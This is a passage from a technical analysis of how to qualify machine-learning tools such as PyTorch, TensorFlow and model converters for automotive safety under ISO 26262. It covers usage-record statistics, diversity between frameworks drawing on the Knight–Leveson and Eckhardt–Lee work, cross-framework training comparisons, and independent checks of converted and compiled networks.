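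To justify their rule that past and future inputs must be identical, Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. The historical record does not contain that input. If a new application occasionally sends it, the software will fail each time, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. They also mention software whose developer was certain that it did not depend on GPS. It soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

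Schäbe and Braband are less strict and think it is enough for the assumptions to be plausible and hold approximately. Ladkin and Littlewood's rule would exclude almost every record of past use. Their example is a customer with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, where one trial covers every input from start-up to shut-down. Hardly any such sequence will have occurred twice, and they cannot see how anyone would show that the same sequences will recur. Similarly, no earlier PyTorch user has trained on the supplier's camera images.

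A workable rule is that the supplier may ignore a difference between past use and the planned use if it can explain why the framework would still run the same code in the same way. Differences in image content will often pass this test. Differences in image size, batch size, numerical precision, GPU type or compiler use will not, because some known torch.compile bugs appeared only with one unusual setting.

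Such differences quickly reduce the number of recorded runs that count as evidence. Suppose 20% of the runs used the supplier's version, 25% of those had the compiler switched on, and 20% of those trained similar image networks at the same precision. Then only 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%, of the runs are comparable. These shares are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, because PyTorch's users do not report their settings unless something goes wrong.

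### Would anyone have noticed and reported a failure?

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, even of failures that other failures mask, which a framework's users cannot provide. Most of the silent bugs that TransFuzz found in PyTorch had gone unreported for years, despite PyTorch's enormous number of users.

A failure enters the public record only if a user sees that something is wrong, suspects the framework rather than their own code or data, and reports it. If users notice one silent failure in ten, suspect the framework in a third of those cases and report a third of their suspicions, about 1% of failures are reported. Analog Devices says that people are used to tolerating software glitches, which can disappear quickly and be hard to reproduce. A machine learning team whose network scores badly may change a setting and train it again. If the second network is better,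 the team has no reason to investigate the first.

The record-keeping can also fail together with the tool. In Ladkin's story the logger itself broke, so it could hardly have logged the failure. A team that evaluates its network with the framework that trained it has a similar weakness, because a defect in the framework could also affect the evaluation.

The supplier could roughly estimate the reporting share by checking how long silent bugs that PyTorch has already fixed had been in released versions before the first report. Long delays in common operations would suggest a low share. The estimate would still be too favourable, because the sample cannot include bugs that nobody has reported.

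### What a million clean runs are worth

Suppose someone presents a million runs without a report of a silent failure. If 1% of the runs are comparable with the supplier's project, 10,000 remain. If users would have noticed and reported 1% of the silent failures in those, the record has the evidential weight of

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100

fully checked runs. The 95% bound on the chance that one use of the tool produces a harmful change is then 3/100, or 0.03. Without the two corrections it would have been 0.000003, which is 10,000 times lower.

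| Share of runs comparable | Share of failures reported | Equivalent checked runs | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 |
| 1% | 100% | 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.3 |

If an assessor revises either share by a factor of ten, the result changes by the same factor. A supplier should therefore present both shares and its reasons for them, not just the final bound.

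The table also assumes that the comparable runs are independent, but many will not be, because people download the same reference networks, follow the same tutorials and repeat the same job with small changes. Suppose the 10,000 comparable runs were 50 different jobs, each repeated 200 times. A defect that affects one of those jobs will probably affect all 200 repeats. If each repeat gives a fresh 1% chance that someone reports it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. The record is then equivalent to about 43 checked runs, and the bound is 0.07. But if the team applies the same inadequate check every time, repeating the job does not make a report more likely. The record is then equivalent to half a run and provides no bound.

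PyTorch users have reported many silent failures, and the supplier has to count any that occurred in comparable runs. In the formula from Clause 14, one reported failure raises the numerator at 95% confidence from 3.0 to 4.7, and three raise it to 7.8. With three failures, the bound in the example would be 0.078. Fixing a failure creates a new version with its own, shorter record, so the supplier can't leave out fixed failures and still count the old version's runs.

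### The exida illustration with "thousands of hosts"

One published example, the TCL2 framework mentioned earlier, seems to support a claim based on popularity. It comes from *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, by four engineers at the safety consultancy exida. Their table entry for tool qualification lists deployment on "thousands of hosts" among the reasons for the rating, along with an independently developed set of validation tests for all safety-related features.

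A supplier should not cite this entry as a precedent for PyTorch, because it concerns an unnamed tool for managing the machine learning lifecycle. The entry for PyTorch and TensorFlow relies instead on using the two side by side. The lifecycle tool entry is also an illustration, not a real assessment. The exida engineers write that their examples show the mapping is feasible, but that complete examples and supporting analysis are beyond the scope of their work.

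If someone offered "thousands of hosts" as evidence, the number would need the same corrections as the million runs. It counts installations, each of which may have been used once or thousands of times. The entry refers to hosts running "the evaluated major version", but a major version can include many releases. PyTorch 2.0 and 2.7 share a major version, and developers fixed dozens of silent compiler bugs between them. If each of 5,000 hosts had supported one project, and the two shares were each again 1%, the record would amount to half a checked use.

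That may be too harsh for a lifecycle tool. A lost or mislabeled stored model is easier to notice than a slightly wrong gradient, so the developers would hear about a larger share of the tool's failures. The independent validation tests are also much better evidence than the number of hosts, and they provide almost all the support in the exida example.

### How to build a better usage record

A group of suppliers could collect a more useful usage history than the public one by planning it in advance. They would freeze one version of the framework and all its dependencies, and agree on a limited set of operations, precisions and GPU types. For every project, they would log the settings and compare a sample of the framework's results with a separate calculation. Each member would have to report every disagreement, along with the number of uses that had none.

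Suppose 20 suppliers each train 30 distinct networks this way, and the comparisons would detect 90% of harmful changes. If all 600 uses are clean, the bound is

3 / (600 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0056.

Those 600 uses provide more than five times as much evidence as the million unobserved runs. To reach a bound of 0.001, the group would need about 3,300 uses. The 90% figure would also need evidence, for instance from injected faults.

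Reporting has to be mandatory because otherwise a member with good checks will look worse than one with poor checks. In Ladkin's story, a sensor maker keeps detailed logs and tells a SIL 2 customer to come back in two or three years. The customer goes to a competitor that logs less than half as much but has followed the development steps in the standard. The assessor approves the competitor's product, and is correct to do so under the rules.

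Freezing the version leaves the group with the defects it already knows about. It would need a list of them, with a way to avoid each one, and a procedure for deciding whether an urgent fix affects code that the members use. Restricting the operations also rules out newer network designs. A supplier that wanted to use the latest layer would have to leave the shared configuration, and the shared record would no longer cover its project.

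In a mailing-list post, *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Ladkin reported that most people discussing the revision of IEC 61508 thought it implausible that companies would have data of the required quality even for SIL 2, which needs millions of hours of operation. But the statistics can succeed in some cases, and Ladkin's talk listed functions that must work 999 times in 1,000 demands as one of them. A training tool that a project uses once per released network is closer to that case.

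A tool vendor is better placed than its customers to run such a scheme, because it controls the releases and hears from every user. Renesas, which makes chips for cars, offers part of what is needed. Guo explains that Renesas analyses how customers are likely to use its own deep learning tools, proposes a TCL for each, and supplies qualification evidence where the level requires it. Guo does not mention logged comparisons or a shared record of failures. The offer does not cover PyTorch or TensorFlow, and Guo considers open-source tools hard to qualify because nobody controls their quality.

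## Using a second framework as a safeguard

A supplier that cannot learn enough from other people's use of a framework can build its network in two frameworks and compare the results. If PyTorch has a defect that TensorFlow lacks, the results should differ, and the supplier can investigate before any car ships. The exida engineers apply this idea to a lane-detection example in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, where the team writes the training procedure in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. They classify both frameworks as TCL1, so neither needs qualification, because the frameworks have different internal architectures and the team tests the final models extensively.

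### What the TCL1 rating assumes

Both frameworks have a tool impact of TI2, so they can reach TCL1 only with a TD1 rating for error detection. Using two frameworks detects errors only if someone runs the same job in both, sets a limit on how far the results may differ, and investigates every difference above it. The exida entry describes no such comparison. It also doesn't specify which of the two models the car will run, and another entry in the same table names only TensorFlow as the framework for the network.

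Other entries in the table give reasons to doubt the rating. In one, the exida engineers judge that two lane-detection algorithms are not diverse enough because the team developed both with the same framework, which might have a systematic fault in a commonly used layer. In another, two networks are too alike because they have similar architectures and were trained on the same data. In a third example, two sets of lane annotations are supposedly independent, but the second is the first shifted by a constant offset.

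PyTorch and TensorFlow need the same scrutiny. Although their internal architectures differ, they may use the same library, take an algorithm from the same source, or contain the same mistake because it was easy for both groups of developers to make.

### Comparing in development and voting in the car

A supplier can run the same network in both frameworks during development, compare the results and ship one model. Alternatively, it can install two networks in the car and have the car compare their outputs while driving. The exida engineers' safety concept includes a vote of this kind between two algorithms, each with its own camera and processing channel. Voting needs more hardware, since each network may require its own GPU or other accelerator.

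What counts as a failure depends on whether the frameworks are compared during development or in a moving car. During development, a disagreement only delays the release until engineers have explained it, so a defect gets through only if both frameworks give nearly the same wrong result. In a moving car, two different wrong results are also dangerous. Even one wrong result is a problem, because a disagreement between two networks does not show which of them is right. The car then needs a third result for comparison or a safe way to operate without one.

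A vote in the car is also a poor way to find framework defects. Networks trained from different random starting weights will disagree on some difficult images even if both frameworks work perfectly. The voter therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and a defect that reduces accuracy on wet roads may go undetected. In development, the supplier can remove most of the harmless differences by giving both frameworks the same starting weights and the same batches of images.

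A second network in the car can help with problems unrelated to tools, such as a dirty camera. One exida example pairs a neural network with the Canny edge detector, a classical image-processing method. Canny has no trained weights, so a defect in a training framework cannot affect it.

Aircraft makers disagree about whether such diversity is worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used separately written versions of its software in the A320, A330 and A340, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that is an important defence against errors in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure from a software design fault in systems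 with diverse software, but too little data was public to show whether spending the money on other methods would have achieved as much.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Diversity works as a safeguard only if programmers who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams each write their own version of the same program, every version runs on each input, and the majority output is used. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million.

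John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment whose full results appeared in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program evaluated 241 yes-or-no conditions for a missile-launch decision. After the students did their own testing, each version had to pass a test of 200 typical inputs, which differed between versions so that the test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs that followed a realistic operational profile.

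Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of the inputs. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson compare their results with those of a later NASA study with four universities, which also rejected independence. A majority vote among three versions fails when at least two of them fail, so if the versions failed independently, the vote's failure rate would be about 3p², where p is the failure rate of one version. The last row of the table applies this formula to the published averages.

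| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions | 27 | 20 |
| Inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 |
| Average failure rate of one version | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure rate of three versions with a vote | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Rate for three versions if failures were independent | 0.0000015 | 0.00011 |

In the Knight–Leveson experiment, voting made the program about 17 times as reliable, but it would have been nearly 500 times as reliable if the versions had failed independently. The NASA versions came much closer to independence, with voting improving reliability about 30 times, compared with the 56 times expected from independent failures. Diversity helped in both cases, but the benefit varied so much that nobody could have calculated it from the failure rates of the single versions.

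### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that 200 test inputs were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 inputs were only an entry check for the experiment. The NASA programmers had used a method closely related to UCLA's newer one, and their versions also failed together.

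The critics also cited a UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight-control program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused coincident failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, which left the teams little room to differ.

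One of the critics' objections fits a comparison between frameworks better than Knight and Leveson's reply does. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that an N-version system produces a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a flight-control computer, but a supplier comparing two frameworks in the office can stop and investigate when they disagree, so only similar errors are dangerous.

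Using professional programmers would not necessarily have helped. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience, yet their program tended to fail on the same inputs as that of a Virginia student with none. Testing may not remove the shared faults either. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight program versions and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused coincident failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who create test data tend to make the same mistakes as the programmers. If this also applies to frameworks, defects shared by PyTorch and TensorFlow will be over-represented among those that neither test suite has caught.

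Knight and Leveson's experiment cannot tell us how strongly failures in two frameworks are correlated. Its programs averaged 554 lines, while PyTorch has well over a million, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. However, the result does mean that a supplier who assumes two frameworks fail independently has to justify that assumption.

### Why separately written programs fail together

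Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how coincident failures can arise without any contact between the programmers. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If two teams work separately, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

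P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E is the average over the operational profile, and Var(θ) measures how much θ varies from input to input. The first term, E[θ]², is the probability that two versions fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

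Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of the inputs and zero on the rest. Each version then fails with probability

0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³,

and both fail with probability

0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴.

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, because once one version has failed, the input must be difficult, and the other version then fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

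Adding versions helps less than it would if versions failed independently. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, a single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 10% of versions fail on the most difficult inputs. A vote among five versions reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions, when five would be enough under independence. Adding versions can even make the system less reliable if most versions fail on some inputs, because the majority will usually be wrong on those inputs.

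For a training tool, an "input" is one complete use, with its model, settings, data and hardware, and a "version" is a framework. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* confirms that the problem gets worse as difficulty varies more between inputs. Difficulty probably varies a lot for these tools. An ordinary convolution on ordinary images is easy for any mature framework, while extreme values and unusual settings triggered many of the known bugs in torch.compile.

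The formula gives the average over many possible pairs of versions, and a particular pair may do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs, for example, never fail together. A later generalisation lets the two tools have different patterns of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if the uses that are hard for one tool tend to be easy for the other. A supplier therefore gains most from a second framework whose weak points differ from those of the first. But the supplier would have to show that they differ, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable software. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that two tools jointly fail less than once in a million uses would take three million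 uses of both.

In the example with θ = 0.1, suppose PyTorch has corrupted the supplier's network. There is a 10% chance that TensorFlow has failed on the same job, so a perfect comparison would catch at least 90% of such failures, and more if some of the joint failures produced different results. A supplier that assumed independence would claim to catch 99.9%.

### What frameworks have in common

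Shared software is the most obvious source of common faults. On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch and TensorFlow both normally use NVIDIA's cuDNN library for convolutions and its cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication. A fault in either library could give the same wrong answer in both frameworks. They also share the GPU driver and any scripts that the supplier uses to prepare the images.

Suppose a share s of the harmful defects is in common software, where the comparison misses all of them, and the second framework repeats a fraction q of the others. Even if the comparison detects everything else, the share it misses is

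s + (1 − s) × q.

With s = 0.2 and q = 0.1, this is 0.28. Reducing q to zero would still leave 0.2, so removing software the two frameworks share may help more than finding a more unusual second framework. The supplier could run one side of a short comparison on a CPU instead of a GPU, which removes the GPU libraries and driver from that side.

Copied algorithms are harder to trace. Developers of different frameworks often implement the same optimizer or layer from the same paper. If the paper contains an error or leaves a step unclear, they may all make the same choice, and comparing the frameworks will show no discrepancy. Language models create a similar problem. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with generating many versions from one specification because language models have made code cheap. A supplier could obtain a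 second implementation of its few operations this way, but a model trained partly on PyTorch's public code might reproduce PyTorch's mistakes.

Similar kinds of bug occur in different frameworks. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, classified 1,000 fixed bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. The figure of 24.3% for bugs with incorrect results comes from this study. They ranked the causes and symptoms in each framework by frequency, and the rankings correlated above 0.8 for every pair of frameworks. The same five causes were the most common in every framework: wrongly implemented algorithms, confused data types, faulty configuration, mismatched array shapes and misuse of internal functions.

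This is weak evidence that the frameworks fail together, because two frameworks can have similar proportions of each type of bug without sharing the same bugs. A correlation of 0.8 between categories of bug does not show whether a particular lane-detection network would trigger a defect in both PyTorch and TensorFlow. The bugs were also distributed differently across the frameworks' components, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in design.

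The fuzzer TransFuzz provides more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took patterns from reports of old PyTorch bugs and used them to look for similar bugs in TensorFlow and Huawei's framework, MindSpore. They found 19 new crash bugs in MindSpore and four in TensorFlow. However, they trace two of the four TensorFlow bugs to an earlier TensorFlow issue, so only two clearly came from PyTorch patterns. MindSpore's developers had evidently made mistakes in the same circumstances as PyTorch's, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead one to expect.

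These numbers do not give a value for q. All 23 bugs were crashes, which are evident when they occur. Zhang and colleagues did not try to transfer silent bugs between frameworks, because the frameworks behave too differently for an oracle written for one to be reliable in another. Where PyTorch's developers had already fixed the original bug, a comparison with the current PyTorch would also have exposed the matching bug in the other framework. The low count for TensorFlow could mean that it shares fewer faults with PyTorch or, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, that the patterns fit its functions poorly.

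A supplier could make its own estimate of q by collecting past silent bugs from PyTorch and running the equivalent code in the second framework. If three of 60 such bugs also gave the wrong result there, q would be about 5%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 14%. This estimate would probably be too low, because people sometimes notice a silent bug when another framework gives a different answer. Bugs that both frameworks share are therefore less likely to be in the collection.

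### A complete training job in PyTorch and numbat

Most comparisons between frameworks cover single functions or finished models. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) compared a complete training job across two frameworks, from text preparation to final evaluation. They adapted the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to 168,574 medical questions and answers, once in PyTorch and once in numbat, a framework they had written from scratch in Zig. Both runs used the same configuration file, which fixed the optimizer, batch size, numerical precision and everything else that determined the amount of arithmetic.

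They compared the two systems at four levels, so that a difference at an early level could explain later ones:

1. Arithmetic: the results of individual operations, and the loss of the untrained model.
2. Loading: every weight after each system had read the released model.
3. Data: the exact sequence of tokens (the units of text that the model reads) that each system produced from the same record.
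4. Training: the loss on 512 held-out examples after every 250 updates, and the size of the gradients.

The final runs agreed closely.

| | PyTorch | numbat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the untrained model | 3.672389 | 3.672389 |
| Held-out loss at the first evaluation | 2.5327 | 2.5314 |
| Held-out loss at the last evaluation | 2.1668 | 2.1635 |
| Median gradient size | 3.238 | 3.240 |
| Largest gradient size | 12.34 | 27.55 |

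Over 42 evaluations, the two systems' held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average and by 0.316% at most. Tran and Dang think the largest gradients differed because the systems batched examples differently.

### The 17 faults

Before reaching this agreement, Tran and Dang found 17 faults. Five caused an obvious failure, such as running out of memory. The most harmful one was silent and unrelated to arithmetic. Qwen3 was trained on conversations with a particular layout of markers around each turn, but the medical text used a generic layout. Correcting this changed the held-out loss by 0.15. Before the correction, the run was 5.8% above the PyTorch reference, even though every training metric looked healthy.

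A misplaced set of trainable weights and an error in the gradients of a matrix multiplication, both arithmetic faults, together changed the loss by only 0.0003. The layout fault changed it about 500 times as much. A supplier of lane detectors should therefore compare the network's calculations in each framework and also the images that reach the network after cropping, scaling and colour conversion. Tran and Dang caution that the factor of 500 is a single observation.

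The small effect of the arithmetic faults also shows that comparing losses is a coarse check. A change of 0.0003 is about 0.014% of the final loss and a tenth of the average difference between the two finished systems, so either system could still contain a fault of that size. Tran and Dang credit the comparison of training runs with exposing both arithmetic faults, and a unit test also caught the one in the matrix multiplication.

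They report finding four more faults in a further experiment, in which they controlled numbat from several programming languages. Go, for example, can move a task from one processor thread to another in the middle of a calculation, and numbat then lost the setting that controls whether it records gradients. These extra versions all used numbat's arithmetic, so their agreement is weak evidence that the arithmetic is right. A supplier that counts its implementations without checking what they share would overestimate its protection.

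The study is much weaker as evidence about PyTorch. Tran and Dang attribute none of the 17 faults to PyTorch, so the comparison mainly helped to debug a new framework against an established one. They write that comparing implementations exposed every fault, but for seven of the 17 they credit none of the checks listed in their table. They compiled the table afterwards from development records. They say the most valuable extension would be to put each fault back and run every check against it.

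Debugging one framework against another can also create agreement between them. When two results differ and one framework is much better known, engineers will naturally look for the error in the lesser-known one. If PyTorch had been wrong somewhere, numbat's developers might have changed correct code to match it. A supplier should resolve each disagreement with a separate calculation and record which framework was wrong.

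### Judging a difference of 0.134%

Tran and Dang did not measure how much two runs in the same framework differ when only the random seed changes. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether 0.134% is small. If repeated PyTorch runs differed by 0.2%, the two frameworks would be indistinguishable by this measure. If they differed by 0.01%, 0.134% would suggest that something was still wrong.

The results weakly suggest a systematic difference between the frameworks. Loss was 0.078% lower in numbat on average. The sign of the difference changed 12 times in 41 steps, which Tran and Dang regard as typical of an unbiased difference, but independent differences centred on zero would change sign about 20 times. Successive evaluations of one run are not independent, so the shortfall may mean nothing. The numbat run also stopped after 8,912 of its 10,536 updates and resumed without the optimizer's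 stored averages, which disturbed the end of the curve. Several runs per framework would be needed to determine whether the difference is systematic.

As Tran and Dang acknowledge, two models with equal losses can still behave differently. One lane detector might do slightly better in tunnels and slightly worse in rain than another with the same average loss. The supplier should compare the models' outputs image by image and separately for each driving condition that matters for safety.

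The study also covers only one small model at full 32-bit precision, with each training run on a single GPU. In Amazon's tests, some silent faults occurred only at low precision or with work split across several GPUs, and this comparison could not have revealed them. Both frameworks also used the same computer, operating system and NVIDIA driver.

A second run need not take long once a second implementation exists. In a separate timing test, numbat processed 457 tokens per second and PyTorch 305, although Tran and Dang do not treat this as a reliable measure of speed. Most of a supplier's effort goes into rewriting the network and its data preparation for another framework and then explaining the differences.

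Much of the benefit of a second framework comes before any training. Tran and Dang recommend first comparing the loss of the untrained model in both systems, which takes minutes, and then the prepared data for a handful of records. The lane-detection supplier could do both in a day or two once the second implementation works, and then compare the gradients for a few hundred identical batches. Training the network to the end in both frameworks would also reveal defects that build up slowly, such as lost optimizer updates, but the supplier would need at least a few repeat runs in each framework to interpret the results. Even then, a TD1 rating would apply only to the operations, precision and hardware that the comparison covered, and the supplier would need another check for the libraries that both frameworks use.

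## Checking the trained or compiled model independently

Comparing two frameworks tests what a tool produced rather than the tool itself. By extension, a supplier that checks everything a tool delivers need not trust the tool. An output check tests what a tool produced without relying on the tool being correct. Suppose the lane-detection supplier's output checks miss at most one harmful change in 1,000. The chance that it releases a corrupted network is then at most one in 1,000, even if every project triggers a harmful defect. The supplier no longer needs the trigger probability, which is hard to estimate from bug reports, fuzzing and field history.

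Under ISO 26262, high confidence in these checks gives even a very complex tool a TD1 rating, and therefore TCL1. But the checks have to come after the last tool that could damage the network. An accuracy test in PyTorch can't detect errors introduced by the converter that later prepares the network for the car.

Deployment is easier to check than training because a converter or compiler starts from a finished network that defines the correct outputs, whereas a training framework has no such reference.

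### Comparing the converted network with the original

In a back-to-back comparison, the supplier runs the original and converted networks on the same images and compares their outputs. The original should run in the framework without compilation, and the converted network should run on the car's chip.

A tight bound is much easier to obtain here than for training, because each image is a trial. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 images without a disagreement show with 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 would produce one. Three million images lower the bound to one in a million, which at 30 images a second still allows about one disagreement every nine hours of driving. The images must be independent draws from the operational profile, so neighbouring frames of a video, which are nearly identical, do not count as separate trials. Rare conditions need their own samples. If 30 of the 3,000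 images show wet roads at night, the bound for that condition is only one in ten.

Many compiler bugs depend more on the network's code than on the image. Li and colleagues collected 116 torch.compile bugs, and the largest group (21.6%) involved operations that overwrite their own input. If a network contains such a bug, a few images may expose it. Other bugs appear only with extreme values or on later runs, so the supplier should add all-black and overexposed images and run the same compiled network many times in a row.

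An independent check also needs a limit on how much disagreement to accept. Wen and colleagues set theirs from measured noise when they compare the gradients of one training step with a reference, and the method would work for a network's outputs too. They define the error as the size of the difference divided by the size of the reference. They then measure noise in two ways, as the difference between two runs of the unchanged setup and as the difference between the reference at low and at full precision. A run fails the check if its error is more than four times the larger of these. The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times the noise in runs with a known defect that failed the check. The second figure leaves out any defects that passed, so it does not show how many smaller ones the limit hides. Where a tolerance could hide a fault, Wen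 and colleagues plant one in a copy of the data and accept the check's result only if it catches the planted fault.

Car chips often use 8-bit whole numbers, and converting a network to that format intentionally changes almost every value. When the chip's results are compared with the original network's, a tolerance wide enough to allow these changes can also hide a small defect. The supplier can avoid this by simulating the same 8-bit arithmetic in separate software, whose results the chip should match almost exactly.

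Comparing only overall scores is a much weaker test than comparing individual answers, because two networks can have the same score and get different questions right. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model for advertising whose developers compared their training software with a reference implementation. The two versions' scores differed by 0.64 percentage points on one public benchmark and 0.24 on another, which the developers took as "confirming functional parity". Comparing the same runs answer by answer would have taken little extra effort.

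Weights can be compared exactly. Before loading a model, Wen and colleagues fill every weight with a "not a number" marker, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. To test the export, they run one training step with the learning rate set to zero, so the exported weights must match the original file bit for bit. This test misses a loading mistake if the export reverses it, because the exported file still matches the original. Wen and colleagues read the conversion code to find the transposed matrices mentioned earlier, and a comparison of one training step confirmed the error.

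### Measured faults in conversion and compilation

Silent conversion errors are common enough to show up in small experiments. Louloudakis (2025), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*, converted three well-known image classifiers between Keras, PyTorch, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. Converting each network from every framework to every other took 36 conversions. A program then compared the top labels that the original and converted networks gave to each of 5,500 images.

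Eleven conversions crashed. Another 15 finished without an error but changed some labels, and 11 of these changed the labels of more than 35% of the images. Only ten conversions left every label unchanged.

| Conversion | Images whose label changed |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet101, TFLite to Keras | 100% |
| MobileNetV2, TensorFlow to Keras | 49% |
| ResNet101, TensorFlow to Keras | 35% |
| TensorFlow to TFLite | 3% to 10% |
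| Between PyTorch and either TensorFlow or TFLite | None |

Small changes should worry a safety engineer most, because nobody would ship a network that gets half its labels wrong. When Louloudakis converted the InceptionV3 network from TensorFlow to TFLite, 4% of the labels changed. The changes were concentrated in certain classes, and every image of one breed of hound received a new label. In another case, the label for a cottontail rabbit changed to llama. A lane detector with a similar fault might lose almost no accuracy on average but fail completely on one type of road marking.

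Of the 25 conversions that finished, 60% were silently wrong, but a supplier should not use this as its own fault rate because Louloudakis ran open-source converters with their default settings on only three networks, all of them several years old. Comparing a converted network with its source was usually enough to find and correct the fault. FetaFix, a tool from the same thesis that compares the two networks' inputs, weights and structure, repaired 93% of the faulty cases.

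In the same experiments, compilation changed no labels. Louloudakis compiled the networks with TVM, an open-source compiler, at three optimization levels and ran them on four kinds of GPU. This is weak evidence because the experiments covered only three architectures. If each architecture counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 151 of 575 bugs in deep learning compilers produced wrong results. That is a share of bugs, and nobody seems to have measured how often a compiler silently damages a network that a company is about to ship.

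### Proving that two versions are equivalent

A comparison on sample images checks only those images, while a proof can cover all of them. Compiler researchers call the proof-based approach translation validation. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the compiler's output computes the same function as its input. It does not have to prove anything about the compiler itself, which may be far too large to verify.

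For neural networks, the proof program represents both versions as graphs of operations and applies rules that never change a result. For example, transposing the product of two matrices gives the same answer as transposing each matrix and multiplying them in reverse order. If the rules can turn one graph into the other, the two are equivalent. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names Aerify, Entangle and Scalify as tools of this type and presents a method that discovers new rules during the proof.

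A missing rule only causes a false alarm, because the program fails to prove something true, but a wrong rule is dangerous because it can let the program "prove" that a faulty network is correct. The proof also covers only the graph and its idealised arithmetic. It still holds if the compiler translates a correct graph into faulty machine code or the chip rounds badly, even though the car gets wrong answers, so the supplier also needs a back-to-back comparison on the chip.

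### Recomputing parts of a training run

Many individual steps of training have a right answer, even though nobody knows the right weights for a new network. A resumed run should continue from exactly the saved state. One training step should produce the gradients that the network's definition implies, and a slow, simple program can recompute them.

Comparisons of this kind were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems in Amazon's tests. Watching complete runs for signs of trouble found only one. In one of the silent problems, the optimizer's step count was lost when a run resumed, and no error message appeared. The resumed run's loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from one another by at most 0.02%.

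Wen and colleagues keep recomputation practical by checking only one step of a network's first few layers. This cannot reveal faults that appear only at the network's full depth or that build up over thousands of steps.

### Rules learned from correct runs

Some faults violate a condition that holds in every correct run. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Some of its layers were small enough for every GPU to hold a full copy, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug in the optimizer limited the size of those layers' gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. In a small reproduction, merging the copies raised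 the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

TrainCheck, a tool built by Jiang and colleagues, finds such rules (invariants) automatically. It records the function calls and weight changes in example programs believed to be correct. It then generates candidate rules from general templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call always includes that one", and keeps those that hold in the examples. It also determines when each rule applies. For instance, a rule that copies stay equal must not apply to layers that the software has deliberately split between GPUs. TrainCheck then checks new runs against the rules and reports any violations.

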